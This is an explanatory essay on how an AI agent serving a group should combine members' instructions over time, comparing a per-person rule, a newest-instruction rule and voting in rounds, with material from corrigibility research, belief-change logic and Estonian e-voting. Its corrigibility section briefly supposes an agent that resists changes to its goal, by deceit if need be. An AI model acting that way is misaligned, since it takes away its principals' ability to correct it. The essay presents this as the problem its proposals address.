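# One current instruction per person: how an agent serving a group can let members revise themselves without overriding each other

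## Why the latest instruction settles matters for one person but not for a group

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as placing orders or editing files, often over days and with little supervision. Its *principal* is the person or group whose instructions it should follow. Several people who can each instruct the same agent, such as a household sharing an assistant or directors jointly running a company's purchasing system, form a *group principal*. With a group principal, the agent must choose a single action based on instructions that different people gave at different times, some of which conflict.

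When one person gives an agent two conflicting instructions, the agent normally follows the newer one. If it did the same with a group, whoever spoke last would make every decision. Under the *per-person rule*, one possible fix, a new instruction replaces only its own author's earlier one, and the agent acts on a combination of everyone's current instructions. Knowing why newness counts for so much with one person helps in judging any such fix, because that reason does not apply unchanged to a group.

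### Principals and corrigibility

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "principal" to mean the human, or group of humans, who should be in charge of an AI. He explained in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* that the word comes from economics, where the principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate to serve the person who delegated.

*Corrigibility* is an agent's readiness to accept correction from its principal. The entry *Corrigibility* on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, describes a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere when people try to correct it or fix mistakes in how they built it. This is harder to achieve than it sounds. If an agent's goal is to collect stamps, it has a reason to stop its operators from changing that goal to collecting bottle caps, by deceit if need be, because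 the change would mean fewer stamps.

Harms (2024) answered in *CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), a series of essays, that an AI's only goal should be corrigibility, which means keeping its principal able to fix its flaws. Potham and Harms (2025) then proposed a programme of experiments for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and agents run. Harms has since reported serious flaws in the approach, and the series' mathematical measure of corrigibility failed. Two questions that the series left open still matter, because they arise for any agent that takes orders.

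Harms asked why a principal's present instruction should take priority over its past ones. A corrigible agent clearly has to respect what its principal ordered yesterday, but if today's order contradicts yesterday's, we want it to follow today's. Harms also asked, "Can a multiple-human team actually be a principal?" and how an agent should behave when its principal seems to contradict itself, and pointed out that this can happen either because the principal is a team or because a single human is inconsistent.

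Harms expects the principals of very powerful systems to be teams. An off-the-cuff sketch in the comments under Harms's *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes fourteen people who together direct such a system, including the presidents of the United States and China or their appointees. All fourteen must agree before the AI accepts a correction, but any one can shut it down. Harms predicted that the group would hit gridlock immediately.

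If developers make no provision for groups, they may get a much cruder system: an AI that is corrigible to whoever is currently interacting with it. *Corrigibility Should Be an AI's Only Goal* (2024) describes this as the likely default and leaves conflicts between different users' corrections as an open problem.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a single agent that assists several people and infers their preferences. One obstacle it had to get around was Gibbard's theorem, which holds that when three or more outcomes are possible, any deterministic method of collective decision either makes one participant a dictator or sometimes rewards a participant for acting against their honest preference. The theorem doesn't apply to a simple majority vote between two actions, so such a vote is a good case for studying the difficulty that timing alone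 creates.

### Why one person's later instruction wins

An agent cannot be useful if it obeys only its principal as they are at the present instant. Every command takes time to arrive, even if only the time sound needs to cross a room, so such an agent would never act on anything.

An agent has to keep track of earlier instructions as well as the latest one. For example, a principal might tell the agent on Monday to keep the house clean this week, then ask it on Tuesday to cook dinner. Once dinner is ready, the agent goes back to cleaning, because Monday's order is a *standing instruction*, which stays in force until the principal replaces or withdraws it or it expires. The agent might check on Tuesday whether Monday's order still applies, but checking already treats the order as having some force.

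Instructions that persist can also go wrong in ways that momentary ones cannot. If the principal has stopped caring about the state of the house by Friday but hasn't said so, Monday's order is a *stale instruction*, one that is still in force but may no longer reflect what its author wants. A request for dinner only if guests come is a *conditional instruction*, one whose content depends on a fact, a date or what other members have instructed.

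Cleaning and cooking are compatible, but *Why Should Corrigible Agents Favor the Present*, a LessWrong essay on Harms's question about time, considers instructions that conflict. On Monday the principal tells the agent to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The agent should clearly buy oranges, but it is hard to say why. Better information on Tuesday, such as news of a sale, is not an adequate explanation, because people forget as well as learn. A student may know less in the summer than during term, but the student's agent should still follow the student's summer instructions. And if better information conferred authority, an agent could refuse today's instruction because the principal will probably be better informed tomorrow.

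According to the essay, the agent also should not fall back on guessing what the principal would now endorse. If orders matter only as evidence of what the principal wants, the agent has a reason to look for better evidence elsewhere, and in the extreme case to take the principal's brain apart to find it.

Lawyers have a maxim for the same situation, *lex posterior derogat priori*, under which a later law repeals an earlier one where the two conflict. One defence of it is that the legislature knew of the earlier law and meant to overrule it. The essay calls this defence helpful but incomplete, and cites an objection from Peter Suber, who has written on how legal rules change. He objects that although statutes can change other statutes, this alone doesn't explain why only newer statutes can repeal others by implication.

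The remaining argument is about correction. Imagine an agent that weighs every order equally, however old, and does whatever it has been told to do most often. For 364 days the principal asks for apples. On the 365th the price of apples soars and the principal asks for oranges. The principal would have to repeat the new order 364 more times before the agent changed course. An agent that always ranked older orders above newer ones would be worse, since no later order could ever change what it did. So when two orders contradict each other, the later one must *eventually* win, or the principal can't correct the agent. A delay of a millisecond wouldn't matter, but a delay of billions of years would make correction impossible. The essay leaves open where between them an agent stops being corrigible.

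On this view, a person's later order overrides their earlier one because giving a new order is the only way they can correct the agent. Being later does not in itself give an order special authority. When several people give orders, a later one may not be a correction.

### The same five votes, from one person and from five

Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve must choose between action A and action B. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each in turn tell the agent to do A, and then Eve tells it to do B. If the agent treats the five of them as it would treat one person, it does B. It is following the *newest-instruction rule*, under which the latest instruction wins, whichever member gave it.

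Two modest criteria show what is wrong with this. The first is *majority rule*, which says the agent should take the action that most members vote for. Majority rule is one *aggregation rule*, meaning a function that turns the members' instructions into one action, and a group could choose a different one, such as requiring unanimity. The second criterion is *order invariance*. In its narrow form, it says that when members vote at roughly the same time, the order of their votes should not matter. Instructions spread over days or weeks need a wider form, which says that the order in which different members speak should not change the action, as long as each member's own instructions stay in the same order. Each member's own order is kept because saying A and then B means something different from saying B and then A.

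With the sequence AAAAB, the agent breaks majority rule, since four members want A and it does B. It also breaks order invariance. If the same five people speak in reverse, with Eve first and Ana last, the votes run BAAAA and the agent does A, although nobody has changed their mind. The agent sides with the majority this time only because Eve did not speak last. If the five spoke in random order, Eve would come last in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so the agent would follow one member against four one time in five.

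Now suppose that Ana is the only principal, and she says A four times and then B. The agent should probably do B, perhaps after confirming that Ana means it, even though following the latest instruction was wrong for the group when the sequence was the same. Counting every order ever given, as the apple-buying agent did, gives the right answer for the group but the wrong one for Ana.

| Who speaks | Orders, in sequence | Action if the latest order wins | Action if every order counts equally |
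|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | A, A, A, A, B | B | A |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve | A, A, A, A, B | B | A |
| Eve, Dev, Chloe, Ben, Ana | B, A, A, A, A | A | A |

Suppose an agent receives four orders for A and then one for B. If all five come from Ana, she has changed her mind, and the agent should follow the latest order. Counting every order would fail her, because she would have to say B four more times to get it. If the orders come from five different people, following the latest would let one person override the other four. Counting every order works for the group in this case.

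The five-vote example comes from a LessWrong discussion of Harms's two questions, where it was used to show that the questions are closely related. A single person over time is a little like a team, because the agent has to combine the orders they give on Monday with those they give on Tuesday. With a group, the agent has to combine orders across members as well as over time. The tentative conclusion was that an agent serving a group probably should not follow an instruction only because it is the latest, since this makes the agent's behaviour unstable and may set the members against each other.

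When the agent switches to B, Dev can switch it back by saying A again, and Eve can then reverse that by repeating B. An agent whose action depends on who spoke last has *recency instability*, which gives its principals good reason to wait until the others have finished or to keep repeating themselves. A group could choose this rule without contradiction, but it would give up majority rule and order invariance.

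The working assumption in that discussion was that votes in one collective decision count together and that later decisions take priority over earlier ones. This is essentially the *round rule*, a rival to the per-person rule, which was not proposed there.

### Self-revision and override

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have asked for A, and Dev and Eve have asked for B. The *current profile* lists each member's current instruction, with a blank for anyone who has none. Here it is A, A, A, B, B, so majority rule gives A. The agent then receives another instruction for B.

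If the instruction to switch to B comes from Chloe, she is replacing her own earlier instruction, which is a *self-revision*. Three of the five members now want B, so the agent should change course. If the instruction comes from Eve, who had already asked for B, nobody's wishes have changed. An agent that switches to B because Eve repeated her request has allowed an *override*, in which one member's instruction cancels the effect of another's.

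The newest-instruction rule produces B in both cases. Counting every order doesn't help either, because in both cases the agent has received three orders for A and three for B. The agent cannot tell from the sequence of As and Bs whether Chloe has changed her mind or Eve has persisted.

The argument from correction supports letting Chloe replace her own instruction, but not letting Eve replace Ana's. A group can correct an agent only through what its members tell it, so if Chloe's change of mind counts for nothing, a real shift in the majority may have no effect on the agent. This is a problem even if a corrigible agent owes its openness to correction to the group and not to Chloe in particular, which is partly what Harms's question about teams is about.

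A group might have good reasons to let one member override the others. In Harms's sketch, any one of the fourteen can shut the AI down against the wishes of the other thirteen. That power is part of the aggregation rule, and every member knows about it beforehand, whereas Eve gets her power to override merely by speaking last. A rule for a group principal therefore has to let members revise their own instructions while allowing override only in the cases the group has chosen. The agent can apply such a rule only if it knows who gave each instruction.

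## The case for keeping one current instruction per person

Under the per-person rule, members can take back their own instructions but not anyone else's. The agent needs only a short record to follow it:

1. At the start, the agent creates one empty slot for each member of the group.
2. When a message arrives, the agent works out who sent it and writes the instruction into that member's slot, erasing whatever the slot held before.
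3. The agent reads the slots together, which gives it the current profile, and applies the group's aggregation rule to choose an action.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 whenever another message arrives.

The action is *f*(Ana's slot, Ben's slot, Chloe's slot, Dev's slot, Eve's slot), where *f* is the aggregation rule. The group has to choose *f*, and *f* has to give an action for every possible profile, including ties and profiles with blanks. In the examples below, *f* is majority rule among the filled slots, with ties going to A.

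### Twelve messages from five people

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev ask for A, and Eve then asks for B. Over the next few days, Dev and Chloe change their minds, Dev changes back, and Eve keeps repeating her request. The table compares the per-person rule with the newest-instruction rule and with a tally of every message.

| What happens | Current profile (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve) | Per-person rule | Newest-instruction rule | Tally of every message |
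|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member speaks once | A, A, A, A, B | A (4 to 1) | B | A (4 to 1) |
| Dev switches to B | A, A, A, B, B | A (3 to 2) | B | A (4 to 2) |
| Eve repeats B three times | A, A, A, B, B | A (3 to 2) | B | B (5 to 4) |
| Chloe switches to B | A, A, B, B, B | B (3 to 2) | B | B (6 to 4) |
| Dev switches back to A | A, A, B, A, B | A (3 to 2) | A | B (6 to 5) |
| Eve repeats B | A, A, B, A, B | A (3 to 2) | B | B (7 to 5) |

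Under the per-person rule, the action changes twice, first when Chloe changes her mind and then when Dev does. One member's change of mind can still reverse a close majority, but Eve's four repetitions have no effect because each one writes B into a slot that already holds B.

By the end, three of the five members want A, but Eve's repetitions are enough to make the tally give B. The tally also undercounts Dev when he first switches from A to B. His old A stays in the count and cancels his new B, as if he had abstained. He would have to say B twice for his change of mind to count as much as Eve's first message.

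### Two conditions that lead to the rule

Anyone who accepts two fairly weak conditions must also accept the central feature of the per-person rule, which is that the action depends only on the current profile.

Call the full list of messages, in order of arrival, the *history*. Each message has an author and an instruction. A decision rule is any method that assigns an action to every possible history. The conditions are:

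- **Deletion.** If a member has sent a message and later replaced it, striking the earlier message from the history does not change the action.
- **Reordering.** If two neighbouring messages have different authors, swapping them does not change the action.

The deletion condition follows from the argument about correction. If a replaced message still affected what the agent did, its author could not fully take it back. The reordering condition is order invariance, stated one swap at a time. It only covers swaps between messages from different authors, so each member's own messages stay in order.

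A decision rule meets both conditions if and only if its action depends on the current profile alone. The "if" direction is immediate, because neither striking a replaced message nor swapping messages from different people changes anyone's latest instruction.

The other half of the proof starts with any history and any rule that meets both conditions. By the deletion condition, removing the replaced messages one at a time leaves the action unchanged. At most one message per member remains, and it is that member's latest. Since no two remaining messages share an author, the reordering condition allows any neighbouring pair to be swapped without changing the action. Repeated swaps can therefore put the messages in alphabetical order by author while the action stays the same.

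The result is a list of each member's current instruction in a fixed order, leaving out anyone who has not spoken. Two histories with the same current profile reduce to the same list, so the rule must choose the same action for both. We can therefore define *f* of a profile as the action the rule chooses for its list, which completes the proof.

The twelve messages in the table illustrate the reduction. Striking out Chloe's first message, Dev's first two and Eve's first four leaves Ana A, Ben A, Chloe B, Dev A and Eve B, which are already in alphabetical order. If Eve's last message had come just before Chloe's change of mind, swapping it with Chloe's and then with Dev's would have moved it to the end.

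The proof also shows that the agent only has to remember the current profile. If five members can each say A or B, there are ten billion possible histories of ten messages but only 243 possible profiles, counting blanks. The group may want to keep the full history for other reasons, such as settling disputes about who said what, as long as the agent doesn't use it to choose the action.

Neither condition is enough alone. The newest-instruction rule meets the deletion condition because the final message in a history has not been replaced and so is never deleted. It fails the reordering condition because swapping Dev's and Eve's messages in the sequence AAAAB changes the action from B to A. The tally meets the reordering condition because order doesn't affect a count, but it fails the deletion condition. After Eve has repeated B three times, the tally gives B by 5 to 4. Deleting her three replaced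 messages would change the result to A by 4 to 2.

Some less obvious methods also fail, such as breaking ties by continuing with the current task. Suppose Ana and Ben say A, then Chloe and Dev say B, and Eve is silent. The vote is tied at two each, so the agent continues with A. If Chloe and Dev had spoken first, it would continue with B, although the profile would be identical. A group that wants both conditions has to settle its tie-break in advance, as the five did when they chose A. It may reasonably prefer to give up a little order invariance to avoid needless switching, but then it is no longer using the pure per-person rule.

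The two conditions allow almost any choice of *f*. A rule that depends only on Ana's slot would satisfy both, and so would one that stops the agent whenever any slot contains an order to stop, like the shutdown power in Harms's fourteen-person sketch. To arrive at majority rule, the group needs further principles, such as giving every member equal weight.

Each condition also has a drawback. A member who has changed their mind five times in an hour may be confused or under pressure from someone else, and the deletion condition requires the agent to ignore those changes. The agent could still ask the member to confirm, as long as the answer goes into the slot like any other instruction. The reordering condition requires the agent to ignore that later speakers have heard the earlier ones and may know more. But if Eve has a good argument for B, she can make it to the others, and those who are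 still paying attention can revise their own slots.

### Revision and merging in the theory of belief change

Logicians have long studied a similar problem in the field of *belief change*, which concerns how a reasoner should adjust its beliefs when new and possibly conflicting information arrives. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) distinguishes two of the field's operations. *Belief revision* combines two pieces of information and gives one of them precedence, usually the new one. *Belief merging* combines information from several sources when none has strict precedence over the others. In these terms, the per-person rule applies revision to each member's successive instructions and merging to the current instructions of different members.

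The usual theory of belief revision includes a *success postulate*, under which the reasoner always accepts the newest item. When a series of reports conflict, the reasoner therefore believes the latest one, however good the earlier ones were. For example, a reasoner who hears that a claim is false and then that it is true ends up believing it.

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, object that giving priority to the newest report makes no sense if the world has not changed between reports. If three friends leave messages on an answering machine about the same party, the listener learns nothing about the party from the order of the messages. Sometimes the older report is better, as when a historian prefers an account written soon after an ancient event to one from centuries later. They would instead rank reports by reliability and merge them, giving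 priority to the more reliable. Ordinary repeated revision is the special case in which each report is more reliable than the one before.

They accept that recency is a reasonable guide when the world is changing, which helps explain why the per-person rule treats several messages from one member differently from messages from different members. What Chloe wants can change between Monday and Tuesday, so her Tuesday message is the better guide to what she wants on Tuesday. Ana's Monday message may also be out of date, but Chloe's message is no evidence that it is.

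Delgrande and colleagues also cite Friedman and Halpern's point that dating each claim lets us treat a changing world as a fixed one. "Chloe wanted A on Monday" is still true on Tuesday, when she wants B. Once the agent has dated Chloe's two messages, they don't contradict each other, and the agent acts on the one that describes the present.

The comparison with belief has limits. The friends on the answering machine are all describing the same party, and they can all be wrong about it. When Ana and Eve ask for different actions, they are exercising a right to take part in a decision, not describing a shared fact. The group could choose to give the last speaker a special right, for instance because that person is on duty. The argument about static worlds shows only that speaking later is not in itself a reason to do so.

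*Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* (Schwind and Konieczny, 2020) formalizes the objection to recency as the *commutativity postulate*, which requires reports to produce the same beliefs in whatever order they arrive. In the paper's example, Yuko is thinking of buying two products and texts her friends for advice. Agathe recommends the first product and Betty the second. Charlie has tried both and recommends neither, and five more friends agree with Charlie. Finally, two friends recommend both.

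Ordinary revision would leave Yuko believing the last two friends. Schwind and Konieczny examine three milder methods, in which each report makes a claim only somewhat more plausible. Even with these, two late recommendations are enough to change Yuko's mind, no matter how many friends have already advised against buying.

The simplest merging method they propose picks the conclusion that contradicts the fewest reports. "Neither product is good" contradicts four of the ten, those from Agathe, Betty and the last two friends. "Both are good" contradicts six, and "only one is good" contradicts nine. Yuko therefore buys neither, whatever order the replies came in.

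This method fits Yuko's case because each friend replies once. It records the claims but not who made them. If Charlie had sent his verdict six times and the other five had stayed silent, it would have produced the same answer. The method deliberately gives repeated claims more weight. For example, one report for a claim and one against leave the question open, but five for and one against lead the reasoner to believe it.

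In the framework that Konieczny and Pino Pérez review, a profile has one entry for each member of a group, so a repeated entry means that another member holds the same view. Under their *majority postulate*, a subgroup's opinion prevails if it appears often enough, which here means that enough people hold it. Schwind and Konieczny reuse the same merging methods with one entry for each message. That makes sense when the messages are independent pieces of evidence, but for a group's instructions it is the tally, and Eve can win by repeating herself. The per-person rule goes back to one entry for each member and lets the member change it.

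Recording who said what is not enough to produce the rule of one current instruction per person. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, label every report with its source and the case it concerns. In their example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a condition. It then emerges that one of them had earlier said another patient did not have it, and that a reliable test had shown otherwise. That mistake is a reason to trust the other doctor about the current patient.

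Under the *Rearrangement* postulate, the order of the reports makes no difference, even when they all come from one source. This is sensible for judging expertise, since a doctor's mistake counts against them whenever they made it. But it would be a serious defect for instructions, because the agent couldn't tell whether Chloe had changed her instruction from A to B or from B to A. The per-person rule has to follow the order of each member's own messages while ignoring the order between members.

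### The same bookkeeping in databases

Distributed databases, which keep copies of the same data on several machines, can use a *last-writer-wins register* to keep only the latest value. The register stores one value with a timestamp. When a machine receives a new value, it keeps the one with the later timestamp. Machines that have received the same set of values therefore store the same one, even if messages arrived late, out of order or twice.

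The per-person rule amounts to five such registers, one for each member. Suppose Ana and Ben each change their instruction from A to B while two copies of the agent are briefly out of contact. One copy receives only Ana's change, and the other receives only Ben's. When the copies reconnect, they keep the later entry for each member, so both now have B for Ana and B for Ben. They don't need to compare when Ana wrote with when Ben wrote.

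The newest-instruction rule uses a single register for the whole group. If Ana and Ben both write to it, the register keeps one instruction and silently discards the other. Engineers know this as the main danger of such registers and avoid them where two people's changes both matter. If each person has a separate register, an instruction disappears only when its own author replaces it.

Separate registers also make it easier to tell which message is the latest. With a single register, all five members' clocks have to agree. If Ben's phone runs five minutes fast, his message could override one that Eve sent three minutes after it. With a register for each member, numbering each person's messages is enough. If Chloe's message 2 arrives before her message 1, the agent keeps message 2 and ignores message 1 when it arrives. Chloe's own devices still have to agree on the order of her messages.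 If she says A on a fast phone and changes to B on her laptop two minutes later, an agent that trusts the devices' clocks may keep A.

### Repeat voting in Estonia

Estonia has run a national version of this system since 2005, when it introduced binding votes over the internet. According to *Introduction to i-voting* on Valimised.ee, the country's official election website, people can vote online from the Monday of election week until Saturday evening. They can vote again as often as they like, and only the last online vote counts. This is meant to protect voters from pressure, since someone who watches a person vote can't know whether that person will vote again later.

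The voter signs each vote digitally, and an independent service time-stamps it. Election officials can therefore tell who cast each vote and which of a voter's votes came last, although encryption hides the choice. They remove the replaced votes, then separate the names from the remaining votes, and only then decrypt and count them.

Some people worried that online voters would have an unfair advantage because they can change their vote and paper voters cannot. Estonia's Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2005, finding that the result includes only one vote from each online voter, with no more influence than anyone else's, however often they vote. The deletion condition expresses the same idea, since the replaced votes make no difference to the outcome.

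A paper ballot cancels an online vote by the same person, and since 2021 voters have been able to do this on election day itself. Which vote counts therefore depends on how someone votes as well as when. A group could adopt a similar rule for its agent, such as letting an instruction given in person outrank a text message from the same member, without giving anyone power over another member's instruction.

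A fair number of people use the right to vote again. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, almost 274,000 people voted online and 23,600 of them, about one in twelve, voted more than once, according to *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot* by ERR News, part of Estonia's public broadcaster. Almost 2,000 people replaced an online vote with a paper one. Online voting was still common in the October 2025 local elections, accounting for 270,818 of the 594,117 votes cast, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025).

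Removing replaced votes can expose an election to tampering. ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, sent experts to Estonia's parliamentary election of March 2023, in which 312,181 people voted online. They reported that auditors had checked the shuffling and decryption of the votes but not the removal of replaced ones. An insider who could alter the system without being detected could have influenced the result by choosing which votes it removed.

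ERR News' *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting* describes a newspaper column that claimed, citing two researchers, that someone could add new ballots to the count at this stage and that auditors had no software to detect it. The head of the State Electoral Office replied that auditors had checked the step by hand and had used a special auditing application in the 2024 European Parliament elections. For an agent, the equivalent safeguard is a log that lets members check that each change to a slot came from the slot's owner.

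Estonian officials read the slots once, after voting has closed, but an agent may act at any moment. If it orders A at noon and Chloe switches to B at one o'clock, her slot will be correct, but too late to affect the order. The reordering condition compares histories that contain the same messages, so it doesn't protect against an agent that acts before everyone has spoken. The group may want to set a deadline for actions that are hard to undo.

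### What the agent has to know

The per-person rule works only if the agent can tell who sent each message, which of a person's messages came last, who belongs to the group, and which earlier instruction a new one replaces.

Mistakes about authorship do more damage under this rule than under a tally of messages. Suppose three members, including Chloe, have asked for A and two have asked for B. Eve then forges a message from Chloe asking for B. A tally would go from 3–2 for A to a 3–3 tie. Under the per-person rule, the forgery replaces Chloe's real instruction, so B wins 3–2.

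ODIHR described an attack on Estonian voters that exploits this. A tampered voting application submits the voter's real choice, then crashes before they can check it. The voter assumes the vote was lost and votes again. This time the application submits a different choice, but when the voter checks, it shows them the first ballot, which looks correct. ODIHR thought the attack would be hard to carry out on a large scale unnoticed, but it considered the weakness critical. Members of a group should be able to see what their slot holds now, since proof that the agent once received the right message is not enough. They should also know that writing again replaces what they said before. Valimised.ee (2025), in its guide to the voting application, warns Estonian voters that if they vote again, only the last vote counts.

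Authorship can be unclear without any fraud. If Chloe writes "Eve wants B too", the message is from Chloe, and the agent should leave Eve's slot unchanged unless Eve has authorised Chloe to speak for her. Some formal theories of belief change record the source of every input for a similar reason. *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (Ebrahimi, 2017) represents each input as a pair, a claim and its source, because how far to trust a claim depends on both.

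The agent also needs a fixed membership list, because the list determines how many slots there are. If Dev has two accounts and the agent treats them as two people, a 3–2 vote for A can become a 3–3 tie. The details listed for each member must be correct too. When online voting opened in Estonia in 2023, officials had loaded an outdated voter register, and 63 people voted for candidates in districts where they were no longer registered. Because online votes could be revised, 59 of them fixed the problem by voting again after officials told them about the mistake. Officials cancelled the votes of the four who didn't respond.

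### When a message replaces only part of an earlier one

The remaining requirement is the hardest to meet because real messages often cover several matters at once. Every message so far has concerned a single choice between A and B, so any new instruction obviously replaces its author's old one.

Suppose the five must also decide whether to act today or on Friday. Chloe writes, "Do A, and do it today." The others also say what they want on both matters, and the agent has the following record:

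| Member | Action | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | Today |
| Ben | A | Friday |
| Chloe | A | Today |
| Dev | B | Today |
| Eve | B | Friday |

The group favours A by 3 to 2, and today by 3 to 2. Chloe then writes, "Make it B."

If the agent replaces Chloe's whole earlier message, her slot now holds B but no day. The vote on the day is then tied at two each, and if the group has agreed that ties mean waiting, the agent will wait until Friday, even though Chloe never withdrew her request to act today. If the agent replaces only the part about the action, which is the more natural reading of what Chloe wrote, B wins by 3 to 2 and the agent does it today.

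Belief-change theorists have argued over the same problem. Schwind and Konieczny repeat an example about a circuit with two components, an adder and a multiplier. Someone learns that both are working and later hears that the adder is not. They have no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works, but a well-known postulate called C2 requires them to give up that belief. C2 treats each piece of information as indivisible, so contradicting any part removes the whole.

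They also quote the logician Daniel Lehmann, who pointed out that people take back information for different reasons. If a source turns out to be unreliable, everything it reported is in doubt, but if a new fact contradicts only part of a report, the rest may well be true. Instructions work in much the same way. "Ignore what I sent this morning" should clear everything in Chloe's earlier message, while "Make it B" should leave the day unchanged.

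One solution is to give each member a separate slot for each matter, making ten in all. Singleton and Booth organise their reports similarly, by source and by case. The agent splits each message into parts, puts each part in its slot, and replaces it only when the same author sends a new part on the same matter. The proof still works if the deletion condition applies to parts of messages and the reordering condition also allows swapping one author's parts when they concern different matters. The action then depends only on what the ten slots hold.

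It can be hard to tell whether two matters are separate. Chloe may have wanted to act today only because a discount on A ends tonight, in which case she never wanted "B, today". Splitting the matters can also produce a plan with little support. After Chloe's change, a majority favours B and a majority favours today, but only Chloe and Dev have asked for both, and in Chloe's case that rests on the agent's reading of her message. If the choices depend on each other, the group might do better to treat "A today", "A on Friday", "B today" and "B on Friday" as four options and keep one slot per member. It would then need an aggregation rule for four options, because majority rule between two would no longer be enough.

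The agent could also replace an earlier instruction only when it cannot carry out both. That works for A and B if they exclude each other. It fails if Chloe asks the agent to buy apples and then writes "buy oranges", since the agent could buy both and she may have meant oranges instead.

When the wording leaves real doubt, the agent can ask, "B, and still today?" Here the other four are split evenly on the day, so Chloe's answer decides it and the question is worth the interruption. If all four had said today, her answer could not change the result, and the agent could go ahead without asking.

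## The case for two rival rules: the newest instruction wins, or the group decides in rounds

The per-person rule is demanding because the agent has to recognise each speaker, store every member's current instruction and work out which earlier instruction a message replaces. Many shared devices do none of this. A light switch stays where the last person left it, even if most of the household would prefer the opposite. This rarely causes trouble, because the last person to touch the switch is usually the one in the room, and anyone can flip it back.

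### When the newest instruction should win

The newest-instruction rule suits a group whose members take turns being in charge. Suppose five members take turns looking after a week-long event. Eve is on duty on Friday and asks for B, but the other four asked for A during their earlier shifts. If the agent weighs all five instructions, the other four can outvote Eve during her own shift. If it follows the latest instruction, each member has control until their shift ends.

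This works only while off-duty members keep quiet. If Eve is on duty and Ana, who is not, texts the agent after her, the agent follows Ana. The group could instead choose an aggregation rule that counts only the current instruction of whoever is on duty, so Ana's text wouldn't override Eve's instruction. But the agent would then need the rota and a way to tell Eve from Ana.

The latest speaker may also know something the others don't. Suppose four members of a group tell the agent to pay a supplier's invoice tonight. At eleven o'clock the fifth member, Eve, hears that the supplier's bank details may be fraudulent and tells the agent to hold the payment. Under the per-person rule she loses 4 to 1 unless she can wake two of the others and get them to change their instructions before the payment goes out at midnight.

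Whether the agent should act on Eve's objection depends on how likely she is to be right and what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong payment loses £1,000 and a needless delay costs £100 in late fees. If *p* is the chance that Eve is right, then on average ignoring her costs £1,000 × *p* and following her costs £100 × (1 − *p*). Following her is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The calculation supports listening to late warnings more than to late messages in general. If the four had said to hold and Eve had said to pay, following her would make sense only if she were right more than 10/11 of the time. Speaking last is also a poor sign of being well informed if people don't read the earlier messages. Ben might say "pay it" at half past eleven without having seen Eve's warning, and under the newest-instruction rule the agent would send the money.

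Speed matters most when someone tells the agent to stop. If Ana sees it deleting the wrong folder, she shouldn't have to collect two more votes while it keeps deleting files. An agent that follows the latest instruction stops at once, but it also starts again if Dev, unaware of the problem, then asks it to carry on with the next folder. For stops to hold, the group has to give them priority over other instructions in its aggregation rule and decide who can lift them.

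The most distinctive advantage of the newest-instruction rule is that the agent doesn't need to know who is speaking. A voice assistant in a shared kitchen may not be able to tell Chloe from Dev, and five colleagues may share one login. Eve gains nothing by impersonating Chloe or opening a second account, since she could get B by asking in her own name. But a stranger who reaches the microphone has as much control as any member. The rule therefore makes most sense where the people with physical access are usually the ones who should decide, mistakes are easy to undo, and members can see what the agent is doing.

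### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, including a *chain of command* for prioritising and reconciling multiple instructions. The levels of authority, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Root covers the parts of the Spec that nothing in a conversation can override. Developers build applications on the model, and users talk to it.

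According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec ranked instructions within a single authority level by putting explicit ones above implicit ones, and then later ones above earlier ones. Authority levels depend on role, so if Ana and Eve both write as users in one conversation, they have equal authority. The second rule would then let Eve's later message override Ana's.

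OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that its updated chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

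Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, if the business deploying Claude explains how to prioritise different users and what authority each one has, Claude should generally follow that. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Under that arrangement, how Claude should treat Eve's message depends on whether its subject is hers to decide.

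### Why a group might decide in rounds

Committees mostly don't work like light switches. They put a question, vote on it and move on. An agent can follow the same practice, which is the round rule:

1. A member opens a round by stating the question and the time when voting will close.
2. Members send the agent their instructions. If someone changes their mind before the close, the agent keeps only their latest.
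3. At the close, the agent applies the aggregation rule to the instructions from that round alone.
4. The result stands until the result of a later round replaces it.

Within a round, the rounds rule is the same as the per-person rule. They differ when the next round opens and the agent empties all five slots. If every message counted as its own round, the rounds rule would be the same as the newest-instruction rule.

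Emptying the slots means that the agent never adds up answers to different questions. Suppose that on Monday A costs £200, and Ana, Ben and Chloe ask for it. By Thursday its price has risen to £350, and Dev and Eve, who have seen the new price, ask for B. The per-person rule gives A by 3 to 2, but Ana, Ben and Chloe asked for A at £200, which is no longer available. They can revise their instructions, but only if they notice that the price has changed. In a round on Thursday, all five would see the new price and could argue about it before voting.

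With rounds, everyone also knows when a matter is settled. If A is a booking in another city, Ben has to buy a train ticket. Under the per-person rule, one member could reverse a 3–2 majority by changing their instruction an hour after he buys it. Once a round has closed, he knows what the group decided and that the decision will stand at least until the next round, so he can stop checking his messages.

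Finally, when the group decides in rounds, a vote that its author has forgotten can't decide anything. Suppose Ben asked for A in March and hasn't thought about it since. In June, two of the other four members want A and two want B. The per-person rule counts Ben's March instruction and chooses A, whereas a round held in June counts him only if he votes in it.

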